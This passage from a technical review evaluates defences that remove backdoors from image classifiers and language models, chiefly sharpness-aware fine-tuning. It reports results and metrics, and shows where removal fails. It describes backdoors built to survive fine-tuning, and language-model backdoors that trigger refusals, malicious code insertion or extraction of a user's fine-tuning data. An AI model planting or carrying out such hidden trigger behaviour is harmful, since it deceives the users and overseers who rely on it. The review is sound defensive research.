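| CLA | Added without changing labels | 99.93% | 10.76% | 3.52% | 84.55% / 90.72% |
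| LF | Low-frequency pattern | 99.06% | 93.89% | 3.81% | 93.01% / 91.07% |
| SIG | Wave pattern, labels unchanged | 97.87% | 5.74% | 0.80% | 84.49% / 91.16% |
| SSBA | Different for each image | 97.07% | 90.04% | 2.80% | 92.88% / 92.12% |
| TrojanNN | Optimised pattern | 99.99% | 35.50% | 4.12% | 93.47% / 92.75% |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 98.90% | 1.26% | 0.96% | 92.80% / 92.87% |
| Average | | 95.71% | 38.81% | 2.47% | 91.24% / 92.10% |

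FT-SAM's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning comes mostly from five attacks: Blended, Input-aware, LF, SSBA and TrojanNN. Ordinary fine-tuning was nearly as good on the two BadNets attacks and WaNet, so a defender would learn little from testing a defence only on those three.

A clean network would probably also have an ASR of about 1%. A network with 92% accuracy misclassifies 8% of images, and if it spreads those mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it assigns about 0.9% of images to the target class by accident. Four of the ten models ended near this level. Blended, LF, CLA and TrojanNN ended higher, at 3–5%, but this doesn't prove that part of the backdoor survived, because a trigger can also obscure the picture and cause ordinary mistakes. A low ASR also doesn't prove that the backdoor can't return.

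Average clean accuracy rose only because of the models backdoored with the two clean-label attacks, CLA and SIG. Those models started at about 84.5%, and ordinary fine-tuning also raised them to about 90%. Over the other eight models, FT-SAM lowered average accuracy by about half a percentage point.

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy more on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Over eight attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 89.64% to 1.16%, compared with 41.76% after ordinary fine-tuning. Clean accuracy fell by 4.17 points, from 56.35% to 52.18%, compared with a loss of 0.6 points from ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues call this drop slight, but it might matter to a user who needs the model for its original task.

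FT-SAM was also more consistent across datasets than its competitors. i-BAU, which trains a model to withstand a worst-case pattern added to its inputs, came closest to FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, with an average ASR of 5.73%, but its average ASR on Tiny ImageNet was 60.54%.

Zhu and colleagues also lowered the average ASR on German traffic signs from 97.71% to 0.57%, with a loss of 0.33 points in accuracy. When they repeated the experiments with VGG19, an older architecture, the average ASR after FT-SAM was below 3% on all three datasets. This was partly easier than it looks, because the VGG19 averages include LF backdoors that had never worked well, with an ASR between 0.42% and 13.83% before fine-tuning.

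Poisoning less of the training data didn't make the backdoors much harder to remove. The average ASR after FT-SAM was 3.91% when 5% of the training data was poisoned and 3.21% when 1% was. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning is unreliable at 1% because the table repeats the figures for 5%, apparently by mistake.

### How much clean data it needs

Zhu and colleagues also varied the amount of clean data while keeping ρ fixed at 2. Averaging their results over the ten CIFAR-10 attacks gives:

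| Clean data | Ordinary fine-tuning: ASR / clean accuracy | FT-SAM: ASR / clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (5,000 images) | 33.26% / 92.24% | 2.29% / 92.46% |
| 5% (2,500 images) | 38.81% / 91.83% | 2.47% / 92.10% |
| 1% (500 images) | 48.30% / 91.12% | 2.18% / 90.38% |

With less clean data, FT-SAM still removed the backdoors, but the model lost accuracy. This would make sense if SAM's steps disrupt the backdoor whichever clean images are used, but preserve useful features only when there are enough examples of them.

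Ordinary fine-tuning gave some erratic results. It left TrojanNN's ASR at 99.61% with 10% clean data, 35.50% with 5% and 99.70% with 1%. More data should not make removal so much worse, so individual runs may vary a lot. Small differences between the methods on a single attack are therefore weak evidence that one is better, but the gap in the averages is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

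FT-SAM can also replace the fine-tuning stage of other defences. Fine-pruning, for example, removes neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes what remains. Using FT-SAM for the second stage lowered the ASR for CLA from 78.72% to 33.76%, but FT-SAM without pruning lowered it to 3.52%. Pruning first also made FT-SAM less effective against LF and SSBA, so combining defences does not always help.

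### The defence effectiveness rating

Zhu and colleagues introduced the defence effectiveness rating (DER) to combine ASR and clean accuracy in one number:

DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2.

ΔASR is the fall in ASR and ΔACC the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. FT-SAM lowered Blended's ASR from 0.9771 to 0.0491, a fall of 0.928, and clean accuracy from 0.9344 to 0.9244, a fall of 0.01. The DER is therefore (0.928 − 0.01 + 1)/2 = 0.959, or 95.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning had a DER of 57.26% on the same model.

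A score of 57% is only 7 points above what a defence scores if it changes nothing. DER also weights a point of accuracy and a point of ASR equally, and it depends on how well the attack worked before the defence was applied. FT-SAM almost completely removed the all-classes BadNets backdoor with practically no loss of accuracy, but scored only 86.69% because the ASR had started at 74.42%. On the one-target BadNets attack, a defence called ABL scored 91.03% despite losing nearly 12 points of accuracy. DER is useful for comparing defences on the same model, but not for comparing results across attacks. A defender can't calculate it for a suspect model, because measuring ASR requires the trigger.

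### Do large weights carry the backdoor?

Zhu and colleagues argue that neurons with large weights carry the backdoor and that FT-SAM removes it by shrinking those weights. A neuron with large weights responds strongly, so its response to the trigger can override the picture's ordinary features.

To test this, they used trigger-activated change (TAC), Zheng and colleagues' measure of how much the trigger changes each neuron's output. In the last convolutional layer, neurons with a high TAC tended to have large weight norms under all ten attacks. FT-SAM reduced these norms, and reduced them more for neurons with a higher TAC.

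FT-SAM's gradients fit the same account, since they were much larger than those of ordinary fine-tuning and were larger for neurons with a higher TAC. When searching for the worst ε, even plain SAM changed neurons with large norms more than those with small norms, and the adaptive limit strengthened this tendency. After FT-SAM, the features of triggered images no longer formed a separate cluster and were mixed with those of clean images.

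All this evidence is correlational. FT-SAM shrinks the weights of large-norm neurons more than those of other neurons, and the backdoor disappears, but the shrinkage might not be what removes it. Zheng and colleagues' pruning comes closer to a direct test, because they zeroed only channels with unusually large norms and the ASR fell sharply in their own experiments.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues also supports part of the explanation, that smaller weights weaken backdoors. They fine-tuned without SAM but added a penalty γ‖w‖² to the loss to shrink all the weights. With γ = 0.001, Blended's ASR was still 74.13%. Raising γ to 0.005 cut it to 7.73%, and raising it to 0.01 cut it to 1.24% but lowered clean accuracy to 89.13%. At 0.05, accuracy fell to 28.44%. The best penalty also depended on the attack, since γ = 0.005 still left the LF attack with an ASR of 33.13%. FT-SAM reduced that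 attack's ASR to 3.81% while keeping clean accuracy at 91.07%.

The adaptive limit seems to matter less than the explanation suggests. When Zhu and colleagues replaced it with plain SAM and set ρ to 0.5, the average ASR rose only from 2.47% to 4.19%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.10% to 91.01%. Plain SAM left a higher ASR on TrojanNN (14.02% against 4.12%) but a lower one on Blended (2.44% against 4.91%). Most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning thus comes from computing the gradient at nearby weights with higher loss, rather than from letting large weights move further.

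### Adversarial neuron pruning, the forerunner

Two years before FT-SAM, Wu and Wang introduced adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which uses clean data to search for harmful weight changes and decide which neurons to remove. It multiplies all of a neuron's incoming weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, choosing δ and ξ within a fixed range, such as −0.4 to 0.4, to raise the clean loss as much as possible. As in FT-SAM, the permitted change is proportional to the size of the weights, but ANP changes all of a neuron's incoming weights by the same factor.

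When Wu and Wang made such changes to backdoored networks, the networks misclassified more clean images than an ordinary network did, mostly as the attacker's target class. In effect, the changes set off the backdoor without a trigger. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron barely activates on clean images, but changing its weights and bias can activate it. This helps to explain how a defence that uses only clean images can affect a backdoor.

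ANP gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which scales its weights, and adjusts the masks to minimise

α × (clean loss) + (1 − α) × (clean loss under the worst neuron changes).

Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so the second term counted four times as much as the first. The masks start at 1. Reducing a mask makes the network more stable if the neuron is sensitive, but raises the clean loss if the neuron is useful. After 2,000 steps, ANP removes neurons whose masks have fallen below 0.2 and restores the rest to full strength. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has few values to learn and can work with little data.

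With 500 clean images, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) lowered the attack success rate below 1% on five of six CIFAR-10 attacks and to 3.98% on the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points. ANP took about four minutes, while ordinary fine-tuning took a minute and a half.

Using more steps to search for the worst change doesn't always weaken the backdoor further. With a budget of 0.1, a Blend backdoor's success rate was 65.19% with one search step and 0.90% with ten. With a budget of 0.4, it was 0.46% with one step and 31.34% with ten. Wu and Wang think a large budget makes too many neurons look sensitive, so a more thorough search can no longer distinguish the ones that carry the backdoor.

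ANP did much worse in Zhu and colleagues' tests than in Wu and Wang's. With 5% clean data, it left an average ASR of 30.12% over Zhu and colleagues' ten CIFAR-10 attacks, including 57.38% for Blended and 97.24% for SIG. Wu and Wang had reported 0.46% and 0.28% for the same two kinds of attack. The two studies used different networks and training settings, and Zhu and colleagues had already raised the pruning threshold from the recommended 0.2 to 0.4 because 0.2 did not remove the backdoors. They suggest that the best threshold varies between attacks. FT-SAM's figures also come from its developers, so they need the same caution.

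After pruning with ANP, fine-tuning with FT-SAM reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 2.57%, compared with 42.28% for ordinary fine-tuning. FT-SAM has an advantage over pruning because it can weaken a neuron that serves both the backdoor and the real task, rather than having to keep or remove it.

### Choosing ρ without the trigger

Zhu and colleagues set ρ separately for each combination of dataset and architecture. For PreAct-ResNet18, they used 2 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on both Tiny ImageNet and German traffic signs; for VGG19, they used 6 on all three. In FT-SAM, ρ limits the combined relative change of all the weights, so these values aren't directly comparable with Foret and colleagues' default of 0.05. If the change were spread evenly over 11 million weights, ρ = 2 would change each weight by only 0.06%.

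They also tried values from 1 to 8 against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that a wide range worked. Small values sometimes left part of the backdoor in place, especially with Blended and LF. Larger values generally removed more of it but could harm accuracy when clean data was scarce. A defender can measure only clean accuracy, not the ASR that the researchers could check for every value.

Foret and colleagues chose ρ by testing several values on held-out data and keeping the most accurate model. A defender who does this could choose the wrong value, because a ρ too small to remove the backdoor may well give the best clean accuracy. A better rule, which follows from the trade-off that Zhu and colleagues describe, is to increase ρ until accuracy on held-out clean images falls by as much as the defender will accept. The defender still won't know whether that ρ is large enough to remove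 the backdoor.

The rule also needs enough held-out images to detect a fall in accuracy. If the true accuracy is 92%, the standard error of an estimate is about 2.7 percentage points with 100 images and about 1.2 with 500. A defender with only 500 clean images has to choose between measuring accuracy well and keeping enough images for fine-tuning.

Another approach, which Wu and Wang suggest for ANP, is to tune the defence on a backdoor the defender has planted. They found that a setting chosen on BadNets also worked against Blend, since changing α had similar effects on different attacks. BadNets would be a poor practice attack for FT-SAM because ordinary fine-tuning already removed it from the CIFAR-10 model, so almost any ρ would appear to work. Blended or LF would be a harder test.

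The defender usually lacks the full training set needed to train a similar backdoored model from scratch. They could instead plant a known backdoor in a copy of the suspect model and look for the smallest ρ that removes it. However, a backdoor added by brief fine-tuning may be easier to remove than one present throughout training, so it would be sensible to choose a ρ somewhat above that minimum.

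### Why SAM can also strengthen a backdoor

SAM strengthens a backdoor if its training data contains poisoned samples. *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to help a defender who has a suspect training set, rather than a suspect model, find the poisoned samples before training the final model. Many detectors train a temporary model on all the data and look for samples with unusual internal features. They work less well when the backdoor is weak, because the poisoned samples' features are then more like those of ordinary samples. Across a range of attacks, detectors and poisoning rates, detection performance had a correlation of 0.71 with backdoor strength, measured by the highest TAC values.

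Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the temporary model with SAM to strengthen the backdoor. SAM raised the TAC of the neurons that already responded most to the trigger and could lower it in others. It also increased the weight norms of the backdoor neurons, whereas FT-SAM shrinks them. Because SAM made the features of clean images more variable, the team rescaled the features before passing them to the detector.

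They tested five detectors on ten CIFAR-10 attacks with 5% of the data poisoned. On average, the share of poisoned samples caught rose by 34.38 percentage points. A detector called Beatrix improved most, going from catching 5.0% of the Blended attack's samples to 99.8%. SAM alone raised Beatrix's score to 79.8%, and the rescaling accounted for the rest.

The method also sometimes increased false positives. With the activation-clustering detector, the false-positive rate on BadNets rose from 0.1% to 13.3%, which would mean discarding about 6,300 clean images from a training set of 50,000. When only 0.1% of the data was poisoned, the detectors caught on average no more than 60% of the poisoned samples, even with SAM.

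A small example shows why the outcome depends on the data. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 on triggered images and 0.1 on clean ones. The network multiplies this output by a weight v and adds the result to the target class's score. Without this neuron, the correct class leads the target by 5 points. With v = 10, the target leads by 5 on triggered images, and the correct class leads by 4 on clean ones.

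On a clean image with its correct label, raising v increases the loss, so a training step lowers v. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, the gradient for v is 0.0018. Plain SAM with ρ = 5 instead computes the gradient at v = 15, where it is 0.0029, so SAM lowers v faster.

On a triggered image with the attacker's label, lowering v increases the loss, so training raises v. The gradient at v = 10 is −0.0067, but SAM computes it at v = 5, where the two classes are tied, and gets −0.5. SAM's step is therefore 75 times as large, and it strengthens the backdoor. In both cases SAM makes the network's answers harder to disturb, including the attacker's answer on the triggered image.

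If the neuron's output on clean images were exactly 0 even after SAM's change to the weights, the gradient for v would be 0 and fine-tuning on clean data would leave v unchanged. If some of the defender's supposedly clean images contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, SAM may reinforce the backdoor.

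## When sharpness-aware fine-tuning fails

FT-SAM updates weights using only the loss on clean data, so it does not change a weight that has no effect on that loss, even if the backdoor depends on that weight.

### A backdoor that clean data never activates

For a single weight w_i with clean-data gradient g_i, the formula for FT-SAM's perturbation becomes

ε_i = ρw_i²g_i/‖Tg‖.

If a weight's gradient g_i is zero, its perturbation ε_i is zero too, however large the weight is. Dividing by ‖Tg‖ doesn't help, because it scales every weight's perturbation by the same factor. Suppose two weights both equal 1 and have gradients of 0.1 and 0.001. With ρ = 0.1, FT-SAM perturbs the first by about 0.1 and the second by only about 0.001.

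A unit that stays off for every clean input has gradients of exactly zero on clean data. Suppose it outputs h = max(0, u·x + b), where x is the previous layer's output, and the network multiplies h by an outgoing weight v. If u·x + b is negative on every clean input, h is zero on all of them. The gradient for v is proportional to h, so it is also zero. The gradients for u and b are zero too, because a tiny change in either leaves the unit off. A trigger that makes u·x + b positive can still switch the unit on and send a strong signal to the attacker's class.

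Weight decay can still move these weights, because it shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever its gradient. Many training set-ups use it, but the effect is slow. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, a common setting, plain gradient descent multiplies a weight by 0.999995 at each step. After 1,000 steps, about the length of FT-SAM's run on CIFAR-10, the weight is about 0.5% smaller. Momentum, which carries part of each step over to the next, could increase this reduction to about 5%.

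FT-SAM can also change the unit's weights if perturbing earlier layers switches the unit on for clean images. Suppose the unit outputs max(0, a − 1), where a is the output of an earlier neuron and is at most 0.95 on clean images and 3 on triggered ones. If FT-SAM's perturbation raises a by 10%, the largest clean value becomes 1.045 and the unit switches on for some clean images. Its weights then have a nonzero gradient at w + ε, so the step can change them even though ε did not. If a never exceeded 0.5 on clean images, the perturbation would have to more than double it. Wu and Wang's experiments suggest that weight perturbations can activate many ordinary backdoors without the trigger, because worst-case weight changes made their backdoored networks give the attacker's answer on clean images.

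Whether fine-tuning works also depends on the amount of clean data. If one clean image in 1,000 activates the unit, a random set of 500 images has a 61% chance of containing none that activate it, compared with 8% for a set of 2,500.

The usual test attacks don't seem to depend only on neurons that are inactive on clean images. In a comparison with fine-pruning, Zhu and colleagues removed those neurons and did no fine-tuning afterwards. The ASR was still above 97% on seven of eight attacks and 78.57% on the other, while clean accuracy fell to 75–85%. Most of each backdoor must therefore have run through neurons that clean images also activate, which FT-SAM could change. Its good results on those attacks are little evidence that it would remove a backdoor that uses only inactive neurons.

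### A backdoor in a flat region

A backdoor can also survive because the weights have to move a long way before it stops working. *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) compared three groups of BadNets backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The first group lay in a flat region of weight space, where small weight changes barely raise the loss. The second was hardened against ordinary fine-tuning but not trained for flatness, and the third had both properties.

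The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after four defences, each using 5% of the training data. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model, then uses that copy as a teacher while fine-tuning the original.

| Backdoor | No defence | Fine-tuning, rate 0.005 | Fine-tuning, rate 0.01 | NAD | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.64% | 14.08% | 1.79% | 1.21% | 2.50% |
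| Flat region | 100% | 28.60% | 3.14% | 0.72% | 99.99% |
| Hardened, not flat | 99.99% | 96.31% | 40.52% | 80.00% | 6.13% |
| Hardened and flat | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

FT-SAM failed completely on the flat-region backdoor, which NAD and ordinary fine-tuning at the higher learning rate removed. FT-SAM did much better than either method on the hardened backdoor that was not flat. Other versions of that backdoor gave similar results, with an ASR of 2.84–13.6% after FT-SAM. A defender who tries only one kind of fine-tuning could therefore leave in place a backdoor that another kind would remove.

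Pham and colleagues explain why the backdoor persists by approximating the loss on triggered images. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d raises this loss by at most about ½λd², where λ is the largest curvature. To raise the loss by 1, the weights must move at least √(2/λ), which is 0.14 for λ = 100 and 1.41 for λ = 1. The researchers also found that clean-data gradients early in fine-tuning were much smaller in the hardened, flat models than in ordinary ones. Fine-tuning therefore moves the flat models' weights less, even though those weights must move further to remove the backdoor.

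FT-SAM also loses its main advantage when the loss is flat around the backdoored model's weights. It takes larger steps than ordinary fine-tuning because it uses the slope a short distance from the current weights, and in a flat region that slope is still small. A model trained on both clean and triggered images could well be flat for both, so this problem could arise even though the defender measures the slope on clean images and the backdoor depends on triggered ones.

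This doesn't explain why FT-SAM did worse than ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate, which cut the flat backdoor's ASR to 28.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy from 90.20% to 87.59%, while FT-SAM raised it slightly to 90.49%. One explanation consistent with this, though the experiment doesn't test it, is that ordinary fine-tuning drifted out of the flat region and damaged both the backdoor and the real task, while FT-SAM, which favours flat regions, stayed inside it.

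The result doesn't fit easily with the theory that FT-SAM removes backdoors by shrinking neurons with large weights. Pham and colleagues offer that theory as a possible reason why FT-SAM removed the hardened backdoors that were not flat. Zhang and colleagues had found that sharpness-aware training on poisoned data increased the weight norms of backdoor neurons. If the flat backdoor had large norms too, FT-SAM should have removed it easily. Pham and colleagues don't report the norms, so they may have been small. Alternatively, large norms may help FT-SAM only where the clean loss also curves sharply. In the formula, a large weight permits a large perturbation, but the step that follows depends on the gradient at the perturbed weights.

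Pham and colleagues tested the flat-region backdoor against weaker fine-tuning than they could have. They set ρ to 0.05 and used half the learning rate and half as many epochs as Zhu and colleagues, who set ρ to 2 for FT-SAM on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for plain SAM. Their version of FT-SAM left even an ordinary Blended backdoor with an ASR of 33.13% on CIFAR-10, compared with 4.91% in Zhu and colleagues' test. On traffic signs with a smaller network, ResNet-20, the ASR was still 85.86%. A larger ρ might have removed the flat-region backdoor.

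Backdoors that were both hardened and flat survived in a wider range of tests. Across four attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, their ASR after FT-SAM was at least 97.9% in ResNet-18 classifiers. In the smaller ResNet-20, the lowest ASR was 88.89%, for the SIG attack on CIFAR-10. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 99.8% when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, and fine-tuning for up to 200 epochs did not lower it. An attacker needs full control of training to build such a backdoor, so the threat comes from models that someone else trained, not from poisoned data in the defender's own training run.

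### Removal that ruins the model

FT-SAM can also remove the backdoor but leave the model too inaccurate to be useful. Pham and colleagues tested ordinary backdoors on ImageNet-10, a set of about 10,000 training photographs in ten classes. Five percent of that set is only about 500 clean images, or 50 per class. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR. Both kinds of fine-tuning used the same learning rate.

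| Attack | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 89.65% / 99.36% | 73.27% / 6.71% | 37.08% / 6.79% |
| Blended | 89.12% / 99.70% | 72.35% / 2.91% | 66.08% / 1.41% |
| SIG | 89.27% / 99.87% | 75.38% / 1.67% | 63.31% / 5.00% |

On BadNets, FT-SAM reduced accuracy by 52.57 points and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it by 16.38, with practically the same attack success rate (ASR). The low ASR is also unimpressive, because a model that misclassifies 63% of images would assign 7% to the attacker's class by chance if its mistakes were spread evenly across the wrong classes.

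Scarce data can't be the whole reason, because Zhu and colleagues' models lost less than a point of accuracy on average with 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The ImageNet-10 classifiers were trained on far fewer images, and larger ones, so their useful features may have been more fragile. The settings were probably also too aggressive for this dataset, since ordinary fine-tuning lost 14–17 points as well. With a lower learning rate, FT-SAM might have done less damage but also left more of the backdoor.

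Clean accuracy can mislead a defender about whether FT-SAM has removed a hardened, flat backdoor. On ImageNet-10, FT-SAM left a BadNets model of this kind with 83.08% accuracy and an attack success rate (ASR) of 84.96%. The other BadNets model had lower accuracy but no working backdoor, so a defender who chose between them by accuracy alone would keep the backdoored one.

Other removal methods also reduce accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, where FT-SAM lowered accuracy by 4.17 points, Zhu and colleagues found that adversarial neuron pruning lowered average accuracy from 56.35% to 42.27% and NAD lowered it to 49.05%. Both methods also left more of the backdoors working than FT-SAM did.

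Benchmark accuracy may not reveal the damage that backdoor removal does to a language model. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, studied a removal method that edits the weights directly once the defender knows the trigger. They took the difference between the model's average internal activations on triggered and ordinary prompts as the direction that carries the backdoor. Then they changed the weights so that the model could no longer add anything to its activations along that direction. In Qwen3-4B, this direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, and deleting it made the model more likely to answer such requests. Preserving four refusal directions during the edit largely avoided the problem. FT-SAM works differently, but a defender who uses it on a chatbot would still need to check refusals as well as accuracy.

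### Language models after clean fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning sometimes removes a language-model backdoor almost completely. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) describes a test on GPT-Neo-2.7B, an early open model. More training on ordinary text cut the backdoor's ASR from 97% to 6% when the text came from books, 13% when it came from web pages and 37% when it came from Wikipedia. The model's ASR was also 6% before the attacker planted the backdoor. The number of steps needed to remove the backdoor didn't seem to depend on how long the attacker had trained.

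*Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate of a BadEdit backdoor in a Llama model from 100% to 1% and raised sentiment classification accuracy from 66.16% to 95.64%.

Fine-tuning hardly weakens some other backdoors. When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on clean data, the ASR fell to 0–22.5% for backdoors that steered the sentiment of an answer, but stayed at 95–100% for those that made the model refuse requests or insert malicious code. They also cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could persist through safety training, which teaches a model to behave acceptably.

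The shape of the loss around the backdoor may explain part of this difference. *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that many language-model backdoors disappear when users fine-tune the model for their own tasks. The researchers shifted the weights by controlled amounts and measured the loss on the backdoor's behaviour. Conventional backdoors sat in a narrow, sharp basin of the loss, so even a modest shift in the weights disabled them. Backdoors in broader basins kept a high attack success rate after clean fine-tuning, across three open models and three downstream tasks.

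Pham and colleagues found much the same pattern in image classifiers, which makes a link between flatness and persistence more credible. Researchers in both studies measured the loss on triggered inputs, but a defender has only clean data and can't tell from it whether a backdoor's basin is narrow or broad.

A backdoor can also survive fine-tuning because the clean data is largely unrelated to it. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker extract the data on which a later user fine-tunes the model. The extracted text matched the user's data more closely as that fine-tuning increased from one epoch to ten. The researchers think the backdoor survives because its instruction is so unlike the user's instructions that training on them barely affects it. This is a weaker form of the zero-gradient problem, because both kinds of instruction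 use the same weights, but training on each may change those weights in different directions. The match also depends on how well the model has memorised the user's data, so it can improve without the backdoor getting stronger.

### Why LoRA fine-tuning forgets less

Many users lack the resources to fine-tune every weight of a language model, so they train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA makes a backdoor in the base model much harder to remove. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) planted backdoors in BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, then fine-tuned the models on clean data for three classification tasks. The trigger was either the rare token "mn" or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) averaged over the three models and two triggers.

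| Clean task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 36.1% | 97.8% |
| CR (product reviews) | 54.5% | 95.9% |
| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | 99.6% | 100.0% |

Full fine-tuning was unreliable. The attack success rate (ASR) afterward ranged from 9.35% to 100% in individual tests, and on CoLA fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor. For SST-2 and CR, the attacker had planted the backdoor using other reviews, so the clean data covered nearly the same task. For CoLA, the attacker had used film reviews, but the defender fine-tuned on grammar data. This fits the idea that clean data weakens a backdoor mainly when it exercises the same part of the model, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

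A common explanation for LoRA's weakness is that a low-rank update can't express enough. Luong and Chen argue that the update is too small and points in unhelpful directions. They treat the model as one linear layer with weights W + sΔW, where s scales the adapter's update. Suppose that on a triggered input the original weights favour the attacker's class by βσ, where σ is the largest singular value of W and β measures the strength of the backdoor. Suppose also that the scaled update favours the correct class by sατ, where τ is the largest singular value of ΔW. The number α is high if the update strongly supports the correct class and reacts little to the trigger. The correct class wins if

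sατ > βσ, or s > (β/α)(σ/τ).

For example, if σ is 20, τ is 0.5, β is 0.5 and α is 0.25, s must exceed 80. An ordinary LoRA adapter uses a much smaller scale.

When Luong and Chen increased s after training, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as the formula predicts. At s = 128, clean accuracy fell as well, so scaling up the whole update has the same drawback as a large learning rate.

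Another proposed explanation for LoRA's small updates is that the poisoned model can already do the task. One BERT model scored 86% on product reviews before any fine-tuning on them, so it had little left to learn. This can't be the only reason, because LLaMA scored 51% on SST-2 before fine-tuning, about as well as guessing. LoRA raised its accuracy to about 96%, so the adapter clearly learned the task, yet the ASR was still 100%.

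Luong and Chen's modified method, RoRA, increases the adapter's influence on the model. During training, it randomly switches off parts of the original weights and discourages the update from aligning with their main directions. Afterwards, it scales the update until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights. On SST-2, this left an attack success rate of 2.31–17.05% with hardly any loss of accuracy. Since RoRA's updates are still low-rank, low rank alone can't explain why LoRA is so poor at removing backdoors. RoRA was less reliable on CoLA, where the sentence trigger still worked on 60.06% of inputs for BERT and 74.90% for RoBERTa.

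### Would sharpness-aware removal work on language models?

Direct tests of FT-SAM on large language models are hard to find. Luong and Chen don't include it in their comparison, and none of the earlier language-model defences that Kim and colleagues review uses sharpness-aware minimisation. The most similar defence in their review is probably BEEAR, which perturbs the model's internal representations instead of its weights. It looks for perturbations that produce unwanted responses, then fine-tunes the model to respond safely despite them. On the BadEdit backdoor in Llama, BEEAR left an ASR of 9.86%, worse than the 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

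The image results don't clearly predict when FT-SAM would help. Ordinary fine-tuning may be enough to remove a backdoor in a narrow basin, in which case FT-SAM would double the computation for little benefit. Pham and colleagues' experiments suggest that FT-SAM, like ordinary fine-tuning, could fail to remove one in a broad basin. FT-SAM would be most useful against backdoors that survive ordinary fine-tuning, such as the refusal and code-injection backdoors in Gemma, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on those.

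When FT-SAM is applied through a LoRA adapter, it perturbs only the adapter and never the frozen weights that contain the backdoor. The first step can also fail. The adapter's update is BA, and B usually starts at zero so that the adapter initially changes nothing. FT-SAM scales its perturbation of each weight by the weight's size, so B gets no perturbation. The gradient for A is also zero, because A has no effect while B is zero. Both parts of Tg are therefore zero, and the formula for ε divides zero by zero. Adding a tiny constant to the denominator avoids the error, but the first step is then ordinary fine-tuning.

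Full fine-tuning avoids this but takes a lot of memory. FT-SAM must store either the perturbation or the original weights while it computes the second gradient. For a model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the extra copy takes 14 gigabytes.

### Mitigation in the TrojAI programme

In its second phase, which began in 2022, TrojAI asked teams to neutralise backdoors as well as detect them. Reese and colleagues describe three ways to neutralise a backdoor: change the model's weights, reject suspicious inputs, or clean the inputs before the model processes them. For example, an image filter can clean an input by blurring away fine detail, where many triggers lie.

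The programme scored these methods by their fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in ASR / ASR before) × (clean accuracy after / clean accuracy before).

For a model with no backdoor, the first factor is 1. For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, replaces clean accuracy. A method that changes nothing gets a fidelity of 0 on a backdoored model, but would get 50% on Zhu and colleagues' defence effectiveness rating. Fidelity also falls further than that rating when a method ruins the model. Against BadNets on ImageNet-10, FT-SAM gets a rating of 70% but a fidelity of only 0.39, while ordinary fine-tuning at the same learning rate gets a fidelity of 0.76.

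SRI International reported results from the June 2024 image-classification round. Its own method, permutation symmetric meta-analysis (PSMA), compares a network's activations on a new input with its activations on 300 reference images. One version rejects inputs that look triggered, and the other corrects the activations so the network can still give an answer.

| Method | Remaining ASR | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
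|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

The text of the chapter gives the last fidelity as 0.94. Either figure is far better than pruning's, but PSMA does not remove the backdoor. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it has to run alongside the model for as long as the model is in use. SRI also trained PSMA on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with backdoors, which an ordinary defender wouldn't have. In a separate trial of the activation-correcting version, the attack success rate was still 17.8% with reference images from the right domain and 29.0% with images from another.

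Clean models were 51% accurate after pruning, which is a reason against treating every downloaded model as a precaution. Most downloaded models probably have no backdoor, so the treatment would damage them without any benefit.

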